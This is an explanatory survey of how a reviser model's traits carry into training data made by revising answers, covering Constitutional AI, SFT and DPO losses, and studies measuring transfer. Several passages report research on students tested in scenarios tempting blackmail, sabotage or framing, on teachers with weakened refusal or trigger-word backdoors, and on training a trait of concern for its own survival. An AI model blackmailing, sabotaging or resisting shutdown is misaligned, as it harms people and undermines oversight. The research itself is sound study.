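# How a Reviser Model's Biases and Values Carry into Training Data Made by Revision

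## How training data is made by rewriting answers

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers or on judgments of which answer is better. Much of this material now comes from models because people cost more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a single human judgment at about a dollar or more, against less than a cent for one from a frontier model.

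One common way to make training data is revision. A model called the reviser receives an existing answer, the draft, with instructions for improving it, and writes a new version. The model that later trains on the new versions is called the student. The draft can come from a person, another model or the reviser itself. Developers use revision to get a particular improvement, such as safer advice or clearer reasoning, but that improvement comes as part of a text the reviser wrote.

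### Training on answers and on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train on a revised answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, the student receives the prompt and the answer so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student to make the actual next token more likely. The loss is the sum of −log π(token | everything before it), where π is the student's probability. Every token has equal weight, so those in a corrected fact count no more than those in an opening pleasantry. Lambert points out that when the teacher (any model whose outputs train a student) stays fixed, minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing a standard measure of distance between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, which means SFT trains the student to write like the teacher.

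Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Together they make a preference pair. Write π₀ for the probabilities of a frozen copy of the student from before training. The loss for one pair is then

−log σ( β · [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how firmly training holds the student near the frozen copy. The loss falls as the gap between the two terms widens, and it depends on nothing else. Both answers can therefore become less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) links this problem especially to pairs that differ very little, and describes a variant called DPO-Positive that penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. A draft and a light revision of it are just such a pair.

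*DCRM* (2025) sorts the common preference datasets by who wrote the two answers in each pair and who labeled them. Some datasets pair two answers from one model, ranked by a reward model (a model that predicts which answer people would prefer). Others pair answers from different authors, and sometimes the stronger model's answer is automatically labeled as preferred. Lambert describes this last practice for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and whose rejected answers came from one with 0.6 billion. Revision produces pairs with almost no extra work, since the new version can serve as chosen and the draft as rejected. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) does this with reasoning, pairing a rewrite that merges several solution attempts with each of the original attempts.

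SFT trains on the whole revision, including sentences the reviser left unchanged. When DPO is used on a draft and its revision, an identical opening cancels out of the loss exactly, and the differences drive the update. Some of those differences are edits nobody requested, and the loss treats them the same as requested edits.

### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic describe the procedure that later revision pipelines derive from. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels for harm. Human guidance on harm consisted of a "constitution" of 16 short principles and a few worked examples. The first of the method's two stages works as follows.

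1. The researchers collected 42,496 prompts that people had written to bait a model into harmful replies, and generated another 140,335 with a pretrained model.
2. An assistant whose earlier training had rewarded only helpfulness wrote the draft. Asked for help in hacking a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app.
3. The pipeline drew a principle at random. Each principle contains a request for a critique, which is a written judgment of the draft, and a matching request for a revision.
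4. The same assistant wrote the critique. In the wifi case, it objected that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
5. The assistant rewrote its answer in light of the critique, now advising against the hack.
6. The revision took the draft's place and the cycle began again with a newly drawn principle, for four revisions per prompt.
7. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with revised answers.

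A student trained only on these answers might lose the ability to help with ordinary requests, so the researchers mixed in 135,296 everyday prompts, each with two unrevised answers from the helpful assistant.

The student in step 7 is a fresh pretrained model rather than the assistant that drafted and revised, so all its examples of how an assistant talks come from that one assistant. Some are revisions and others are answers written from scratch, but the proportions are not quite clear. In their overview, Bai and colleagues describe training on the final revisions, which would give about 183,000 revisions and 271,000 answers written from scratch. In their account of the method, they describe training on the revisions from every step, which would raise the number of revisions to about 731,000.

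The researchers inspected samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of later revisions was harder to see. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were still generally less harmful than the drafts. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well, so a capable reviser evidently draws on more than the critique.

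In the method's second stage, a model picks which of two answers better follows a principle, without rewriting either, and its choices are used in a round of reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that this stage made the method famous, while the techniques from the first stage became common practice for filtering and generating data.

### One answer, revised

An invented case shows how requested and unrequested edits end up side by side. A user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in a wooden shed. The draft reads: "Wait until dark, pour gasoline into the nest and light it." The principle calls for the removal of dangerous advice, and the critique objects that burning gasoline could set fire to the shed. The reviser then produces this:

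> Great question! Please don't use gasoline, as it could set the shed on fire. Spray the nest with wasp foam at dusk, when the insects are inside. Wasps are valuable pollinators, though, so you might consider leaving the nest where it is. When in doubt, it's always best to consult a professional.

| Edit | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The gasoline advice is gone | The principle asked for this |
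| A warning about fire | The critique supplied the reason; the principle asked only for removal |
| Wasp foam at dusk | Something had to replace the gasoline, and the reviser picked it |
| "Great question!" | The reviser added it |
| The remark about pollinators | The reviser added it |
| The advice to consult a professional | The reviser added it, perhaps as a cautious reading of the principle |

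The removal is an instructed change, meaning one called for by the principles or the revision prompt. The greeting and the pollinators plainly are not. Cases in between are harder to classify because a short principle leaves much unspecified. Training on a hundred thousand answers that begin "Great question!" would probably affect a student, though a single such answer would hardly do so.

### Drafter, critic, reviser and judge

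In Constitutional AI, one assistant drafted, criticized and revised the answers. Separate models can do these jobs, and it helps to keep the jobs distinct because each lets a model's habits affect the data in a different way. A critique affects the student only through how the reviser uses it. A judge scores or compares answers, which influences which text is kept, though the judge may write none of it.

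To make the training data for *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), four Llama models drafted answers and revised them, five models wrote critiques, and a judge compared each revision with its draft. Three of the five critics were Llama models that also drafted and revised. The researchers then trained the critics to write critiques that led to preferred revisions. GPT-4 judged the final tests, and ties counted half. Revisions that the drafting models made on their own scored 72.6 out of 100 against the drafts. With critiques from a trained critic of 8 billion parameters, the score rose to 84.3. The same models revised the answers in both cases, so a critic can affect revisions it doesn't write.

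Other pipelines combine the roles differently. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic returns a short list of required changes, and the reviser is prompted to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique". The same prompt includes instructions to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short and clear, so brevity is instructed even if no principle mentions it. In *R2-Write* (2026), a pipeline for creative and other open-ended writing, the judge's preferences affect both the revisions and the selection, because the judge writes the feedback used for each revision and then scores the result. Only revisions that score higher than the version before them enter the data.

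A teacher that writes from scratch produces the whole answer. A reviser is a teacher that starts from someone else's text, and it may do anything from deleting one clause to rewriting the whole text. Findings about teachers that write from scratch therefore apply to revisers only by inference, and the inference is weakest when the edits are light.

### Who revises whose text

In the oldest arrangement, a model revises its own drafts. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated this form of the Constitutional AI method on Llama 3-8B, which is far smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model at the center of the original work. The paper's title refers to the risk that small models collapse. Anthropic still uses a modified form of self-revision. In January 2026 it replaced its earlier constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic said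 that its model, Claude, uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers and answers that fit the document's values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline at Anthropic. Claude writes prompts in which an imagined user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, then drafts replies under a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude reads each exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit it as closely as possible. The researchers tested student models on fictional scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The students misbehaved in about 1% of cases after training on the full dataset, and in 19% when the researchers left out the final rewrite. The rewrite clearly had a large effect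 on the students, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changes the constitution called for from the effect of other things Claude put in.

Kutasov and colleagues used a related pipeline for documents instead of replies. They asked the reviser to attend to style and phrasing as well as content, so that the documents would read as though a model that had absorbed the constitution had written them. In this case the developer wants some of the reviser's manner to come through, which makes it harder to tell a requested change from a habit of the reviser.

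A second arrangement has one model revise another's drafts. The reviser is usually the stronger model, but in the best-documented case from a major developer, it was used for its prose rather than its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced solutions that were often correct but hard to read, with languages mixed together. Human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a natural conversational style. A language model then converted more of the data using those rewrites as examples, and people checked the output. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, refined the reasoning and the summaries. One of its prompts forbade it to add reasoning steps or conclusions absent from the original. The finished R1 says "I" more often, where R1-Zero tended to say "we" or avoid the first person, a change DeepSeek wanted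 for the sake of users.

*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reverses this arrangement. Frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, write answers to safety-related prompts, and a judge selects the best. The student model then rewrites the selected answers in its own style before training on them. This extra step makes sense only if its designers expected the student to otherwise learn the frontier models' style along with their safe behavior.

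The third arrangement starts from human text. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and aims to avoid training a student model to state facts it has not already learned. Before training, the pipeline tests the student on each claim in a human answer, and a rewriter deletes the claims that the student fails to recall. One answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the universe's matter. All ten of the student's replies gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the rewriter cut the correct figure and left the rest of the answer unchanged. If no substantive claim remains, a stock refusal replaces the answer. Deleting claims leaves a reviser little room to introduce its own habits, at least when part of the original answer remains.

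Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes safety data built with recipes "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI" together with human revision of responses, but its account of safety training does not identify the model used in those recipes.

Developers judge these pipelines mainly by the improvement they asked for, such as fewer harmful answers or more readable reasoning, but some have noticed revisers making other changes. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model asked only to rephrase its own correct solutions typically shortened them, and the researchers suspected that this might push later training toward brevity. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which used critique and rewriting to prepare data for a reward model of empathy, the reviser often kept changing answers that already had high scores, and left them less coherent or less empathetic. Both observations concern what revisers write, and what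 a student model learns from that text beyond the intended improvement is a separate question.

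## What counts as carry-over from the reviser, and how to measure it

Carry-over is a change in the student caused by traits of the reviser that nobody asked it to pass on. Suppose a reviser tends to open with praise for the question, no principle mentions praise, and the student starts praising questions after training on the revisions. That looks like carry-over, but the student could have changed for other reasons, and measuring carry-over mostly means ruling them out.

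The praise might be a change the reviser was instructed to make. A principle that asks for warmth will probably produce warmer students whichever model does the rewriting. Training itself might also be responsible, since fine-tuning on almost any text shifts a model's behavior, sometimes in ways the text doesn't suggest. The praise could also come from the drafter, because a revision usually keeps part of the draft. A reviser that never writes praise itself may still leave in a "Great question!" that the drafter wrote.

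A change in the student counts as carry-over if a trait of the reviser caused it, whether the change moves the student toward the reviser's own behavior, beyond it or away from it.

### The comparisons a clean test needs

Write x for the prompt, y for the draft and c for the critique. The reviser R then draws a revision y′ from a distribution that depends on all of them:

y′ ~ R( · | x, y, c )

The student trains on pairs (x, y′). In *Beyond Preferences*, for example, a Mistral model trains on only the prompt and the revised answer, and the revision prompt forbids direct reference to the original answer. The draft and the critique can affect such a student only through the wording of y′.

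To test for a trait, a researcher needs a score for it, such as the share of answers that open with praise, and other students to compare with. All the students should start from the same model and train on the same prompts with the same settings.

| The comparison student trains on | Subtracting its score removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The drafts, (x, y) | Effects of fine-tuning in general; most effects of the drafter | Instructed change and carry-over together |
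| Human answers to the same prompts | Effects of fine-tuning in general | Everything that came from models, including the drafter |
| Revisions of the same drafts by a reviser without the trait | Effects of fine-tuning, the drafter and the instructed change | Carry-over of that trait |

Comparing against the drafts takes the least work, because the drafts already exist. Kutasov and colleagues ran something close to this comparison when they left out Claude's final rewrite. The comparison misses some carry-over when a model revises its own drafts, as in Constitutional AI. Those drafts already contain the reviser's habits, and a student trained on them picks up some of these, so subtracting that student's results removes them from the measurement. Human answers provide an outside baseline, but an imprecise one, since they also differ from model answers in length, content and accuracy.

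Separating carry-over from the instructed change requires a comparison with a reviser that lacks the trait. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) define this comparison formally, for teachers that write from scratch, in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They give a model the trait through a system prompt or a little fine-tuning and keep a matched version without it. Both versions generate data from the same prompts under the same filters, and a student is trained on each set. The measure is how much higher the altered teacher's student scores on the trait than the other student. Subtracting the second score removes the effects of the data's format, the filter, the model family and the training settings. Paraphrasing experiments use a neutral paraphraser as the comparison. A commercial model rarely has a matched version that lacks only the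 trait being studied. The nearest substitute is a different reviser given the same drafts and instructions, but it will differ in many traits at once.

Leaving out this control can make carry-over look larger or smaller than it is. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A small Qwen model trained on those numbers rose from 26.3% to 29.8% on a 198-question version of the test. The same model reached 28.3% with numbers from a teacher that had not trained on GPQA, so four of the seven extra correct answers did not depend on the teacher's GPQA training. On another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the student of the benchmark-trained teacher gained 6.3 points, while the student of the ordinary teacher lost 2.6. The teacher's benchmark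 training therefore made a difference of 8.9 points, but a before-and-after comparison would have shown only 6.3. Most of the results come from single training runs, and the three-question difference on GPQA could easily be chance.

### How much of the shift passes through

The numbers in this example are invented. A reviser likes to end with advice to consult a professional. The advice appears in 10% of drafts and 40% of revisions. A student trained on the drafts gives it in 12% of its answers, and a student trained on the revisions gives it in 33%. The pass-through is the shift between the students divided by the shift in the text:

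(33 − 12) / (40 − 10) = 21 / 30 = 0.7

The student picks up 0.7 of the change that the reviser made to the data, but this ratio doesn't show whether anyone asked for the change. Suppose the principle does call for some caution, and a reviser without the habit, given the same drafts and instructions, adds the advice until it appears in 20% of revisions. Its student gives the advice in 19% of answers. Then 7 of the original 21 points came from following the principle, and the other 14 are carry-over. The pass-through for the habit alone is (33 − 19) / (40 − 20), which is also 0.7, so the ratio is the same with or without the instructed third of the student's shift.

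König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, calculate a similar ratio from answers written from scratch. They weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse by altering their internal activations, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained students from the same model families on the answers. They then counted unsafe responses to 100 harmful prompts. The ratio is the difference in unsafe responses between the students of the weakened and normal teachers, divided by the same difference between the teachers. At the strongest setting for Qwen2.5, the normal and weakened teachers gave 4 and 92 unsafe responses, and their students gave 6 and 60, so the ratio was 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2 it was 0.32.

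König and colleagues divide by the teacher's behavior, whereas the invented example divides by a count of the habit in the training text. They needed this denominator because they were studying subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Counting unsafe advice in answers to harmless prompts would have given a shift too close to zero to divide by.

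The ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. At the weakest setting, Qwen2.5's ratio of 1.00 came from just one extra unsafe response by the teacher and one by the student, so it is weak evidence of complete transfer. A ratio measured at one strength also doesn't predict the ratio at another. When a Llama-2 teacher gave 45 unsafe responses, its student gave 5, barely more than the control student's 2. When the teacher gave 94, the student gave 25. A mild habit in a reviser might therefore have no effect on the student even if a strong one would.

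### Rewriting evidence and fresh-answer evidence

Rewriting evidence comes from experiments in which the teacher rewrote a given text. Fresh-answer evidence comes from experiments in which the teacher saw only the prompt x, so y′ did not depend on a draft. Fresh-answer results are a reasonable guide to the most that a reviser could pass on, since a reviser usually keeps some of the draft. They are not a firm upper limit, because a prompt that asks a model to look for faults may bring out a caution that the model rarely shows when it answers a question.

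Every revision comes with its own baseline, the original draft, which helps with measurement. A researcher can count how often a habit appears before and after revision on the same prompts, and can also give identical drafts to several revisers. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave revisers identical drafts for tasks with constraints such as an exact length. Large gaps between revisers remained, and a Llama model succeeded more often with other models' drafts than with its own. No student was trained on the results, but the experiment shows that differences in drafting ability don't fully explain the gaps between revisers.

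Studies that go on to train students mostly use fresh answers, including the early study that looked at the widest range of traits.

### *LLM See, LLM Do*

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer the 52,000 prompts of the Alpaca dataset, which are general instructions not meant to bring out any particular trait. They then trained three students (LLaMa2-7B, the larger LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral) on each set of answers. In two of the six pairings, a model learned from its own text. They call the resulting unplanned changes "passive inheritance", as opposed to deliberately choosing training answers for a wanted trait.

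They measured length on 100 separate prompts. For toxicity, they sampled 25 continuations of each of 300 highly toxic openings, took each opening's worst score on a scale that runs to 100, and averaged those scores.

| Student | Source of the training text | Student's mean length in tokens | Source's own length | Student's toxicity | Source's own toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 148 → 346 | 197 | 65 → 87 | 72 |
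| Mixtral | Mixtral | 148 → 134 | 148 | 65 → 71 | 65 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral | 197 → 330 | 148 | 72 → 77 | 65 |
| LLaMa2-7B | LLaMa2-7B | 197 → 191 | 197 | 72 → 64 | 72 |
| LLaMa2-13B | LLaMa2-7B | 199 → 257 | 197 | 64 → 80 | 72 |
| LLaMa2-13B | Mixtral | 199 → 285 | 148 | 64 → 80 | 65 |

Both students' answers grew longer than their teachers' answer lengths would predict. Mixtral's answers lengthened by 198 tokens after it trained on text from a model whose answers averaged only 49 tokens more than its own. LLaMa2-7B became much wordier after training on text from Mixtral, a terser model. (The paper's discussion puts both increases above 100%, but its detailed figures give 134% for Mixtral and 68% for LLaMa2-7B.) The effect evidently depends on the combination of student and text, because the same Mixtral answers that made LLaMa2-7B wordier left Mixtral itself slightly terser. For the same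 reason, the increases can't be explained by teachers writing longer answers to the training prompts than to the test prompts. The study does not isolate the cause.

Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings. Mixtral became somewhat more toxic even when trained on its own text, and a difference between teacher and student can't explain that rise. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's safety training, and Shimabucoro and colleagues think that may have happened here. Training on LLaMa2-7B's text raised Mixtral's toxicity much more, to well above LLaMa2-7B's own level. Mixtral's probability of toxic output, a related measure, rose from 70% to 99%, the relative increase of about 40% that the paper highlights.

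Social bias gave equally mixed results. One test is whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Mixtral's bias score, summed over six categories, moved toward its teacher's, as most people would expect. It fell from 68 to 44 after training on text from LLaMa2-7B, which scored 42. But when LLaMa2-7B trained on Mixtral's text, its score fell from 42 to 36, away from Mixtral's. LLaMa2-13B's disability score also moved away from its teacher's, rising from 7.7 to 13.9 after training on text from a model that scored 5.7.

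The study also used LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral as judges before and after training, asking them to choose the better of two answers. Training moved each judge's preferences toward its teacher's family. After training on LLaMa2-7B's text, Mixtral chose LLaMa2-based answers 4.4 points more often, and after training on Mixtral's text, LLaMa2-7B chose Mixtral-based answers 2.3 points more often. LLaMa2-7B's agreement with Mixtral's verdicts rose by as much as 13.2%. But a judge's starting model influenced its verdicts more than its training data did, and Mixtral still preferred Mixtral-based answers 55% of the time.

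These shifts may reflect changes in how well the models judge rather than a preference for the teacher's writing, and the study's data fit either explanation. Training on LLaMa2-7B's text also cut Mixtral's agreement with human judges by 9.9 points. A less reliable judge's votes will move toward an even split, which here means more votes for LLaMa2. Training on Mixtral's text raised LLaMa2-7B's agreement with human judges by 4.6 points, and a better judge would vote more often for Mixtral's answers anyway because Mixtral is the stronger model.

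Saying that a student inherits a trait suggests that it comes to resemble its teacher. The source of the text clearly mattered in these experiments, since Mixtral ended up at 346 tokens with one source and 134 with the other. But nobody could have predicted those numbers from the teachers' own averages. Showing that a student changed because of its teacher therefore doesn't show that it became more like the teacher, which needs separate evidence for each trait.

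### What newer work has confirmed or changed

That evidence now exists for some surface traits. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students reproduced their own teacher's typical sentence patterns more strongly than those of other candidate teachers, even after the researchers removed formatting markers that students might have copied. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. Each student's reasoning was about as long as its teacher's, unlike the erratic lengths in *LLM See, LLM Do*. Ability did not carry over in the same way. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark, but its student scored lowest, at 19.7. The best student, at 22.8, had a middling teacher.

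Results for social bias are still less consistent. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) again finds mixed effects when models are trained on generated data. It attributes them partly to gaps between the generating model's answers and human cultural values, and partly to uneven treatment of groups in the generated data.

The amount of data may explain some of the odd directions. Dong and colleagues gave teachers a favorite animal and had them generate only numbers. Students trained on 1,000 examples often drifted toward a related animal, so a teacher that favored tigers could produce a student that favored lions. At that scale, the intended animal stood out from all the alternatives for only 2 of 16 animals, compared with 14 of 16 at 40,000 examples. More distinct examples strengthened the effect even when the researchers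 held the total amount of training fixed. A developer who checks for carry-over on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss it or find the wrong trait.

Under some conditions, other traits do not pass through text at all. Mansurov and colleagues also built teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger word or phrase. Students trained on these teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% refused by untrained models. A habit that appears only in rare circumstances has little effect on text produced in ordinary ones. When students learned from the teachers' full probabilities for each token rather than only the text, they refused 20% of triggered requests.

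All of this evidence comes from fresh answers. Two studies from 2026 come closer to revision by varying who wrote the original answer and who rewrote it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show concern for animal welfare or for its own survival. Either GPT-4.1 or the student itself wrote the first answers, and then one of the two rewrote them to make the reasons for the trait more explicit. Whoever wrote first, GPT-4.1's rewrites gave the student a stronger trait and lower scores on GPQA. Who wrote the first answers also affected the strength of the trait.

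The stronger trait is an instructed change because the rewriting prompt asked for it, but the drop in science scores is not. With the first answers held fixed, accuracy fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60% after rewrites by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Sonnet-5, and only to between 67% and 69% after the student's own rewrites. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the student's own, so de la Fuente and Conmy suspect that the harm comes from text unlike what the student would write. If so, the reviser's unfamiliar way of writing caused a change that does not resemble the reviser. The damage may be narrow, since MMLU, a broader knowledge test, showed no clear difference.

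Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, offer the clearest separation of drafter from reviser so far. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one version to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. These two and the unaltered model answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only questions that all of them could answer correctly. Three smaller models then paraphrased the answers, with orders to preserve the final answer line, and students trained on the paraphrases. The test was a set of workplace decisions in which an operational goal conflicts with human safety. For one of the students, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of decisions that avoided harm changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

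| Original answers from | Paraphrased by Ministral-8B | Paraphrased by Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Qwen3-32B | −14.5 | +18.6 |
| Harm-accepting version | −27.4 | −15.2 |
| Harm-avoiding version | −10.1 | +11.4 |

The original writer's disposition persisted after paraphrasing. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, students of the harm-avoiding version avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one, so attributing the whole change to the reviser would have been wrong.

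The choice of paraphraser also mattered. Starting from the same model's answers, Ministral's paraphrases made the student less careful and Granite's made it more careful, a difference of 33 points. That is larger than the gap between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding originals under either paraphraser. The effect was smaller when Granite-4.1-8B was the student, where the three paraphrasers' versions of the unaltered model's answers gave results within 8 points of one another.

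The paraphrasers had no principle to apply, so instructions about safety can't explain these shifts. It is less clear which of a paraphraser's traits can explain them. The results don't establish that each paraphraser pulled students toward its own level of caution. Each paraphraser's students also trained on a slightly different set of questions, because the researchers dropped questions whenever a paraphrase spoiled the answer.

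## How far written principles decide what the reviser writes

In Tang and Yen's experiments, paraphrasers that had no principle to apply still changed how carefully students made safety decisions. A revision pipeline does supply principles, and a developer might hope that these keep the reviser's own traits out of the data. The argument for that hope has four steps:

1. The principles say what to change.
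2. The reviser applies them faithfully.
3. The rest of the draft stays as it was.
4. So the student learns the principles and nothing of the reviser.

Part of the appeal of Constitutional AI is that people can read its training goals, since a short list of principles is much easier to read than tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues wanted this readability, but they did not suggest that the list settles everything. They describe the method's second stage as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles", which leaves open how far one model's interpretation differs from another's.

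### One principle, two revisions

Take an invented case. A user complains that a neighbor's dog barks all night and asks how to stop it. The draft reads: "Crush a sleeping pill into some meat and throw it over the fence, or get an ultrasonic device that blasts the dog whenever it barks." The principle is to make the answer less harmful but keep it helpful. One reviser writes:

> I'd advise against drugging the dog, because the wrong dose could kill it. You could get an ultrasonic device that sounds whenever it barks. Many dogs soon learn to stop.

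Another writes:

> A dog that barks all night is probably lonely or scared, so I'd avoid anything that would distress it. You could ask your neighbor whether it could sleep indoors.

Both revisions leave out the pill and offer help. They differ on whether an unpleasant noise counts as harm to a dog, and on whether the user mainly needs a quiet night or a better arrangement with the neighbor. The principle doesn't settle either point. A student trained on thousands of revisions like the first would probably treat animals differently from one trained on thousands like the second, yet an auditor who checked the two datasets against the principle could pass both.

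A longer principle could mention ultrasonic devices, but the next request would raise something else it doesn't cover. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this problem is general. Even a perfectly clear principle can leave open which features of a case matter and how much weight it has against other principles, so someone has to judge, however long the list of principles is. Razeghi adds that a finished dataset can look faithful to its principles even though the judgments behind it came from elsewhere and can no longer be recovered. The argument establishes that applying principles requires judgment, but experiments are needed to measure how much that judgment varies between models.

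### Models reading the same specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues measured that variation in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had three models write requests that force a choice between the two. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests produced wide disagreement across most of the models.

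Each company trains its models toward its own document, so models from different companies could be expected to disagree. But five of the twelve were OpenAI models that share one published specification, and these five disagreed strongly on 26,295 scenarios, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous situation asks how to build tools for self-defense. All five models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and all the answers passed a check against the specification. A student model trained on the first kind of answer would be noticeably more useful than one trained on the second, but equally compliant.

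The researchers built these scenarios to provoke conflict, so the counts don't measure how often models disagree on ordinary requests. The evidence also comes from models writing new answers rather than revising existing ones, and the five models differ in size and training as well as in how they read the document.

The study's compliance judges were closer to critics in a revision pipeline, because each read the full specification alongside a finished answer. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the answer declined. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a passage that allows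 polite pushback, while Claude objected, citing one that lets users have their own material transformed. The refusal would probably have stayed in the data if Gemini had been the critic, whereas Claude's objection would have required a reviser to write the slang version. No judge was consistently stricter than the others, so a developer couldn't correct for such differences by making one critic more lenient.

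Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles fails to settle which answer is better. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from two public safety datasets against 21 principles, one principle at a time. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers, and in some others no principle favored either. The researchers then inferred each model's priorities from the answers it preferred when principles conflicted. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had broadly similar priorities, though DeepSeek ranked "be helpful" higher than the other two. GPT-4o's role in deciding what each principle favored may have affected the results. Still, the similarity suggests that leading models may differ more over particular cases than over which values matter.

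### Whether revisers do what the principle says

Even a principle that leaves nothing to interpretation won't necessarily produce the same behavior in every model. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models followed explicit rules for counting the specific items in a text and calculating their share of it. The median count was 12 for OpenAI's model and 100 for Gemini. The models' word counts for the texts also differed, although counting words isn't a matter of interpretation. Revising is a different task from counting, so these results are only indirect evidence about revisers.

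Bai and colleagues tested revision in the original pipeline and found that even inaccurate critiques generally led to less harmful revisions. They scored revisions with a preference model trained on human judgments of harm. Revisions written after a critique scored slightly better than direct revisions at every model size, but the difference was very small among large models. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might show how the model was reasoning, but the results weaken that case. If a revision improves even when its critique is wrong, and nearly as much when there is no critique, then the critique is a poor guide to why the reviser wrote what it did.

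Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles from which the pipeline drew, and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. If the exact wording of the principles steered the reviser closely, changing the list ought to have had a visible effect. The flat scores suggest that the revisions depended largely on the model's existing sense of what is harmful. This evidence is weak, though, because many of the 16 principles are general and nearly the same in meaning, and a single harmlessness score would miss differences in tone or emphasis. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions but did not measure the variety.

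The revisers followed the written principles and removed most of the harmful content, but the principles gave much less guidance on what should replace it.

### How much of the draft survives

The revision request in the wifi example includes no instruction to keep any of the draft, and the revision keeps none of the draft's advice. When a whole draft is harmful, there is nothing to keep, so the reviser in effect writes a fresh answer with the principle in its prompt. Many of the prompts in Constitutional AI were designed to elicit such drafts, so findings about fresh answers may apply to that data more directly than the word "revision" suggests.

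Other drafts need only light changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured what models do to such drafts, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays were written in 2021, and each came with comments from an expert and the student's own second draft. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the first drafts with the same comments, under five instructions ranging from general improvement to correcting the grammar. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

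The models also changed what the essays argued. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the student's conclusion.

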